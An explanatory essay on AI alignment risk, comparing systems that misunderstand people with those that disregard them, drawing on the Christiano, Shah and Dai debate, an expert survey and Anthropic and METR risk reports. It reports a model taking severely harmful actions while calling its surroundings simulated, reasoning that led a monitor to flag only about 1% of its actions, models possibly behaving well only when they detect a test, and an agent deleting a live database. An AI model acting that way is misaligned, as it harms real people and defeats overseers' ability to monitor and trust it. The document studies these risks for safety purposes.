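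One explanation is that models learn to answer questions and to complete long tasks in different parts of training, and that lessons from one don't fully carry over to the other. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may have happened with Mythos 5. METR suggested something similar about o3, because METR's tests look more like the training in which models pursue high scores than the training in which they learn to follow people's wishes. If so, the model's answer is typical of how it answers questions, but engineers can't infer from it which considerations guide the model during long tasks.

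A model's answer also depends on who it thinks will read it and when it is asked. Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers under ordinary questioning, and in 27% when Anthropic told it that its operators would not read them. Early in the incident, soon after settling on its plan, it admitted possible harm in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero. An investigator who asked only then would have concluded that the model had no idea it might hurt anyone. Later in the run, after a summary replaced the model's history for the second time, the figure rose again and settled at around 30%.

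Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, using a tool that translates it into ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the translation suggested that those surroundings were real. This is weak evidence because the tool sometimes makes things up, but it fits the suspicion that the model's stated confidence was not entirely genuine.

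Researchers have more experience interpreting a model's written reasoning and answers than edited replays, so Anthropic trusts the reasoning and answers more. But replays seem more useful for deciding whether a prediction steers a choice, because they measure what the model does when a fact changes. A model's explanations can also mislead an overseer. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs, which reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did in the incident, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as unreal. When Anthropic gave the program only the record of the task, it flagged about half.

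### Systems that recognise a test

Nearly all these diagnoses depend on simulated replays, and a system that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it. If it thinks its targets are fake, it may do things it would never do to real people, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. It may also behave better than usual because it thinks somebody is checking its conduct, and then the test misses the danger.

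AISI found signs of both. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the replies it was getting were fabricated, and Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the replayed attack for a similar reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it answered correctly 45% of the time. The newer Anthropic models suspected such a test much more often, and they were also the ones that seldom or never attacked. AISI can't tell whether they have better motives than Mythos 5 or are just better at noticing when they are being tested. In earlier tests, two Claude models made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved well because they knew they were being evaluated.

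In Anthropic's own simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every one of those runs, the model had said that the surroundings, or the people in them, were fake. It was right, and the results can't show what it would have done to people it thought were real.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while attacking a real person. OpenAI also found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. A water controller that avoids harming residents only when it believes they are real would be dangerous to connect to real valves, even if it had correctly recognised every simulation so far.

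## Which danger is greater, and how risk assessments weigh them

Developers who can tell a system's inability from its lack of motivation still have to decide whether to work mainly on making systems care about what people want or on making them better at working it out. Christiano, Rohin Shah and Wei Dai had the best-known argument about this choice in 2018, in the discussion under Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*.

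### The case that motivation matters most

Shah read Christiano's definition as dividing the work of building good AI into two tasks. The motivation task is to build a system that tries to do what people want, and the competence task is to make it skilled enough to succeed. Researchers had more often divided the work into first defining the behaviour they wanted and then looking for a way to make a system optimise for it.

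Shah preferred Christiano's division mainly because it puts the most urgent difficulty in one place. A system that is trying to help can still make mistakes, but he thought it much less likely to cause human extinction. He allowed for exceptions, such as a well-meaning system that builds a successor with worse motives.

He also expected errors in motivation or competence to do less damage than errors in a definition of good behaviour. If designers get the definition slightly wrong, a powerful optimiser can turn the mistake into a disaster, as the water controller did when its proxy left out the homes. He thought incompetence would probably lead to small problems. Slightly flawed motivation might be tolerable too, if corrigibility is as broad a target as Christiano believes. Shah added that people seem to manage the motivation task already. He could imagine someone sincerely trying to help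 him, but not someone who could work out the ideal behaviour for his goals.

Shah granted that the division is imprecise and that few people had worked with it. Many researchers also expect any sufficiently intelligent system to behave as if it were maximising some fixed quantity, which would bring back the problem of defining the right one, but he did not find that argument compelling.

His expectation of small harms seems right for a system that makes a few decisions and gets feedback on the results. It is less convincing for a system that searches through thousands of plans, because the search favours plans whose harm the system has underestimated. A well-meaning tree-planting system that didn't know people don't want to starve could choose the same farmland as an indifferent one. It would stop once the farmers explained, but it might already have ploughed up the harvest.

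Shah was later lead author of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety strategy, which sets similar priorities. It divides severe harms into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (those that arise from the way many people and systems interact). A misaligned system is an adversary to its developers, whereas a system that makes a mistake fails to predict what its action will lead to.

The strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment because Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely. They think ordinary safety engineering should work about as well on an AI system's mistakes as on human ones. For example, if a power-grid agent would mistakenly overload a line that needs maintenance, it will do the same in a test, where engineers can catch the problem. But an agent trying to cause an outage might behave perfectly until the test was over.

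But ordinary engineering depends on testers thinking to test the case that fails, or on accidents small enough to learn from. Aviation became safe partly because investigators could study one crash and change every other aircraft, which would have been impossible if the first crash had involved them all.

### How a well-meaning system could do as much harm

Dai found the division useful but doubted that all the urgent problems concern motivation. Christiano's definition classes at least two of them as problems of competence: helping people understand their own values better and protecting those values from manipulation by other AI systems.

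In a draft posted in the discussion, Dai listed ways well-meaning AI systems could accidentally corrupt human values. They could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. Suppose people in a region have spent a century learning to share a river, and their AI system makes it possible to move the river. The old rules don't cover who may do that, and people have had only a week to work out new ones.

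AI systems could also invent things that people cannot resist, such as much more addictive versions of today's video games and social media. They could also produce philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, even when people sincerely ask for help thinking. For example, if the region's council asks how much weight to give to people who will live there in 300 years, a well-meaning system might mistakenly argue for giving them none. If nobody on the council can find the flaw in the argument, the council could decide to drain the aquifer.

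Researchers can often find inputs, called adversarial examples, that make a trained network give absurd answers. Dai suspected that human moral judgement has similar weak points. A system that tries to find a better world by searching millions of possible policies for the one people would like best may choose one that exploits such a weakness, without intending to fool anyone.

He acknowledged that new technology would cause some of these problems even without AI, but he worried that AI would speed up technology more than it would speed up people's understanding of how to use it safely. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give this worry some support, since the most persuasive models tended to make less accurate claims. But those models were following instructions to persuade, and a well-meaning system might take more care.

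Shah thought a well-motivated system would easily realise that it should help people understand their values. Dai agreed, but said helping them seemed much harder than realising it should. Shah was less hopeful about defending people against manipulation, which takes great skill and leaves no time to acquire it, though he considered that problem further away. Dai asked why he thought it was further away, and added that even a distant problem needs people working on it now, because if they found good evidence that it was very hard, they might persuade the world to slow down or stop.

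Dai and Christiano also discussed a system that creates simulated minds and makes them suffer because it hasn't understood that their suffering matters. Christiano did not count this as a failure of alignment, because the system is trying to do what its operator wants and makes a moral error. A system that secretly plots to kill everyone is different because it knows people would object and hides the plot for that reason. But he conceded that a system could, in principle, kill everyone while trying to do what they wanted.

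Dai then argued that if a system models its user less well than a typical person would, it must either turn down many requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano replied that modelling the user well is only one of many factors in how dangerous an assistant is. He also saw no clear reason why a system at human level overall would be worse than a human at understanding people.

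Christiano agreed that nobody should settle priorities by choosing a definition, and wrote that it was not obvious that alignment mattered more than the problems Dai had raised. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about how likely each disaster is and how much researchers can do about it.

### Their estimates in 2018 and since

Christiano and Dai both gave numerical estimates in 2018. Christiano estimated that misalignment would reduce the future's value by about 20% if AI became superhuman within 20 subjective years (years of thinking time, which may differ from calendar years). He thought work on how human values change was about a tenth as cost-effective as work on alignment. Dai thought the two risks were comparable and put each above 20%.

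These estimates conflict less than they seem. A loss of 20% is an average, so it could mean a one-in-five chance of losing everything or a certain loss of a fifth. Christiano's "tenth" compares the benefit of extra work on each problem, not the size of the problems. Extra work can help more with one of two equally large risks if researchers have a promising approach to that one and hardly any idea what to do about the other.

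In 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a further 15% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future in some other way during a period of rapid change, for example by driving itself crazy or making unwise commitments. This second danger is close to what Dai had worried about, although well-meaning AI would not cause all of it. Christiano stressed that his numbers were rough and changed from day to day.

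Dai has since become more pessimistic. His main hope, apart from a lasting pause in AI development, had been for systems that are both aligned with people and good at philosophy. He now suspects that these two aims conflict. Philosophers have not settled what values are, so a system that is good at philosophy should be unsure too. If there are objective moral truths, for instance, they may sometimes require something other than what people want, so the system can't be certain that it ought to serve human wishes. Training it to be certain may teach it to reason badly about values or to hide its doubts.

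He is unsure how much weight to give this argument. Developers might avoid the conflict by building one system that studies philosophy but takes no action, and others that follow instructions but don't attempt philosophy. People would still have to judge whether the first system's philosophy was any good.

### Comparing the dangers

Which danger is more likely depends on how bad a failure must be to count. Today's models make many small mistakes about what people want, and they will make more as people ask them questions whose answers nobody can check. Failures of motivation are probably rarer, but the incidents of summer 2026 show that capable models sometimes go ahead with actions they have called harmful.

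The unmotivated case is probably worse once it happens, because the system has a reason to keep people from interfering. A system that causes harm by mistake has no such reason, unless it is so confident that it treats objections as errors. Harm can also be permanent without being violent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish human extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people might stay alive and even prosper but lose any realistic way to regain control of their future. Disempowerment could happen gradually, as people delegate one decision after another. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for one step towards catastrophe, such as an AI system causing an accident, is not evidence for later steps, such as the accident spreading or recovery becoming impossible.

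People would get more warning from a system that fails to predict their objections than from one that predicts them and has a reason to hide its plan. But a well-meaning system that has talked people into a mistake may give the least warning, because those people would see nothing wrong. For example, the council that drained the aquifer would report that the decision was excellent, and so would anyone it had convinced.

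This also limits the best argument for well-meaning systems, which is that they accept correction. Someone has to notice a mistake before it can be corrected, and the people who would normally notice may be the ones whose judgement has changed. Correction is much more dependable for practical mistakes, such as forgetting the dialysis clinic, because the patients will complain whatever anyone has told them.

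More power makes all these failures larger, but it makes some more likely and others less likely. A system that cooperated while it was weak may turn against people once it is powerful. A well-meaning system should make fewer elementary mistakes as it gains power, because it has good reason to learn. But it will also face more questions that nobody has faced before, and its wrong arguments will be harder to resist.

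Since the comparison goes one way on some points and the other way on others, the overall ranking depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a powerful system disregards what people want, and that this would cost 30% of the future's value. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that well-meaning systems lead people badly astray, at a cost of 10%. The expected losses are

disregard: 5% × 30% = 1.5%

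well-meaning error: 30% × 10% = 3%

With these invented numbers, well-meaning error is twice as bad. The table shows how easily the order changes.

| What changes from the starting numbers | Expected loss from disregard | Expected loss from well-meaning error | Greater danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5% | 3% | Well-meaning error |
| Disregard has a 10% chance | 3% | 3% | Equal |
| Disregard has a 20% chance | 6% | 3% | Disregard |
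| Disregard would cost the whole future | 5% | 3% | Disregard |
| People catch and reverse half the well-meaning errors | 1.5% | 1.5% | Equal |

Few people could give a good reason for choosing 5% over 10%, yet that choice alone determines whether well-meaning error is the greater danger or an equal one. The smaller danger can also be the better one to work on. Suppose a year of research could remove a tenth of the loss from disregard but only a hundredth of the loss from well-meaning error. In the first row, working on disregard would then reduce the loss by 0.15 points, and working on error would reduce it by 0.03. Christiano's "tenth" is based on this kind of reasoning.

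### How 272 experts rated the risks

Formal surveys of AI risk have the same problem, with many more categories. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Risk Repository sorts 1,725 documented risks into 24 groups, three of which bear directly on power and understanding.

"AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" covers misaligned behaviour, including reward hacking. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" covers abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deception, hacking and weapons design. "Lack of capability or robustness" covers systems that perform unreliably, especially in critical applications or tasks that require moral reasoning.

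Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate these three groups of risks. They answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and could revise their ratings after seeing each other's anonymous answers and reasons. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 120 to 127 claimed expertise in each group. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years, first assuming that governments and companies did nothing new about AI risk, and then assuming pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

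| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Goals in conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | At least 5% | Between 5% and about 10% |

Saeri and colleagues give no exact figure in their text for lack of capability. The range in the table follows from their statements that, with safeguards, every risk stayed above 5% and only five other risks stayed above 10%. The experts therefore rated conflicting goals with safeguards at most about four points above lack of capability, and possibly slightly below it. Shah's argument might lead one to expect a much larger difference.

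The survey's definition of catastrophe partly explains this, because it includes financial losses of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths. A badly designed trading system might cause such losses without threatening anyone's survival. Forecasting tournaments that asked about 800 million deaths by 2030 produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who have no record as forecasters and may be more worried than other experts.

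The categories also overlap. The study defines dangerous capabilities as those that can cause harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure, so adding that row to the others would count some disasters twice. The incapable case has no row of its own, since its power belongs under dangerous capabilities and its poor grasp of people belongs under lack of capability.

The experts' comments show how hard it is to keep the groups apart. One expert discussed a programming agent that deleted part of a company's live database while working through its own list of subtasks. The expert classed this as a conflict between an AI goal and a human one, then imagined a laboratory system that creates a deadly virus while trying to solve a human problem. In Google DeepMind's terms, either case could be a mistake if the system did not know what would happen.

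Another expert took a similar view of unreliable systems to Shah and colleagues. This expert thought catastrophe was possible if fragile AI components ran critical national infrastructure without backups, but that stress testing, fail-safe design and human oversight would shift most of the harm to the study's "minor" and "substantial" levels, which cover fewer than 100 deaths.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 30 countries backed, also treats unreliable performance and loss of control as separate risks, though it classes both as malfunctions. The report, published in February 2026, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control in a way that left no clear path to regaining it, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It also warned that models were getting better at telling tests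 from real use. Its reassurance therefore rested on the limits of what systems could do, and it was published before the incidents of that summer.

### How companies combine ability and motive

Assessments of particular models usually evaluate what a model can do separately from what it would do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running outside the companies' control. In a June 2026 progress report, METR judged ability partly from eight open-ended challenge tasks, including hacking METR's own systems. It judged motive from real incidents, which it charted by how far the agent overreached and how deceptive it was.

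The most detailed example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which mainly covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Its argument about misalignment combines claims about ability, motivation and safeguards.

| Kind of claim | What Anthropic concludes |
|---|---|
| Ability | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Motivation | Expected harm from known misalignment is low |
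| Motivation | Severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive is very unlikely |
| Motivation | Expected harm from severe misalignment that is unknown and appears only in some contexts is low |
| Safeguards | They are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment |
| Safeguards | They are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unknown, pervasive misalignment |

The weakest safeguard claim is that no model has undetected bad motives. Anthropic bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. According to the report, the claim could be wrong if models have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, or if their abilities and inclinations change suddenly with scale.

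Anthropic's risk assessments have become less reassuring. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from that summer's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low".

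The report's other threat models cover chemical and biological weapons and AI that automates AI research. None is about a well-meaning system that leads people into a moral mistake. So the reports may measure the danger Shah worries about quite carefully but barely address the one Dai worries about.

Three METR researchers reviewed the misalignment argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was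 weaker than public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their agreement on the rating therefore matters less than their disagreement about the reason for it, because a rating based on the system's weakness no longer holds once the system becomes stronger.

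### What happens as capability rises

Invented numbers make this easier to see. A simple estimate of the risk from one model is

risk = chance it is able × chance it would try × chance safeguards fail

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance that it would try if it saw an opportunity, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The risk is 0.05%. Now suppose a successor is just as likely to try and has the same safeguards, but has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe. The risk is 2.5%, fifty times higher. If the successor is also better at evading its monitors, so that safeguards fail 90% of the time, the risk is 4.5%.

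To bring 2.5% back down to 0.05% through better motives alone, developers would have to cut the chance that the model would try from 10% to 0.2%. They would also need much stronger evidence that they had succeeded. Twenty-nine test runs without an incident are enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, that a model misbehaves in 10% or more of comparable situations. Ruling out a rate above 0.2% would take about 1,500 clean runs, and each would have to seem as real to the model as a real opportunity.

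Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They point out that a widening gap doesn't prove that control has failed, since existing safeguards may have been stronger than necessary. But a developer can rely on that extra margin only after measuring it, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that such measurements are still poor.

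An AI system with little power to act can do little harm, whether it misunderstands what people value or understands and disregards it. Once a system is powerful, developers need evidence that it understands people well enough, and separate evidence that it will act on that understanding. For example, a perfect record of honesty would not show that the system could predict what people in an unfamiliar community would object to.

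Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones.

It is also getting harder to show that capabilities are limited. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was "very low". By August, according to the commentary on the new report, models were scoring so high on Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area that the tests were no longer informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed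 Anthropic's early-warning threshold.
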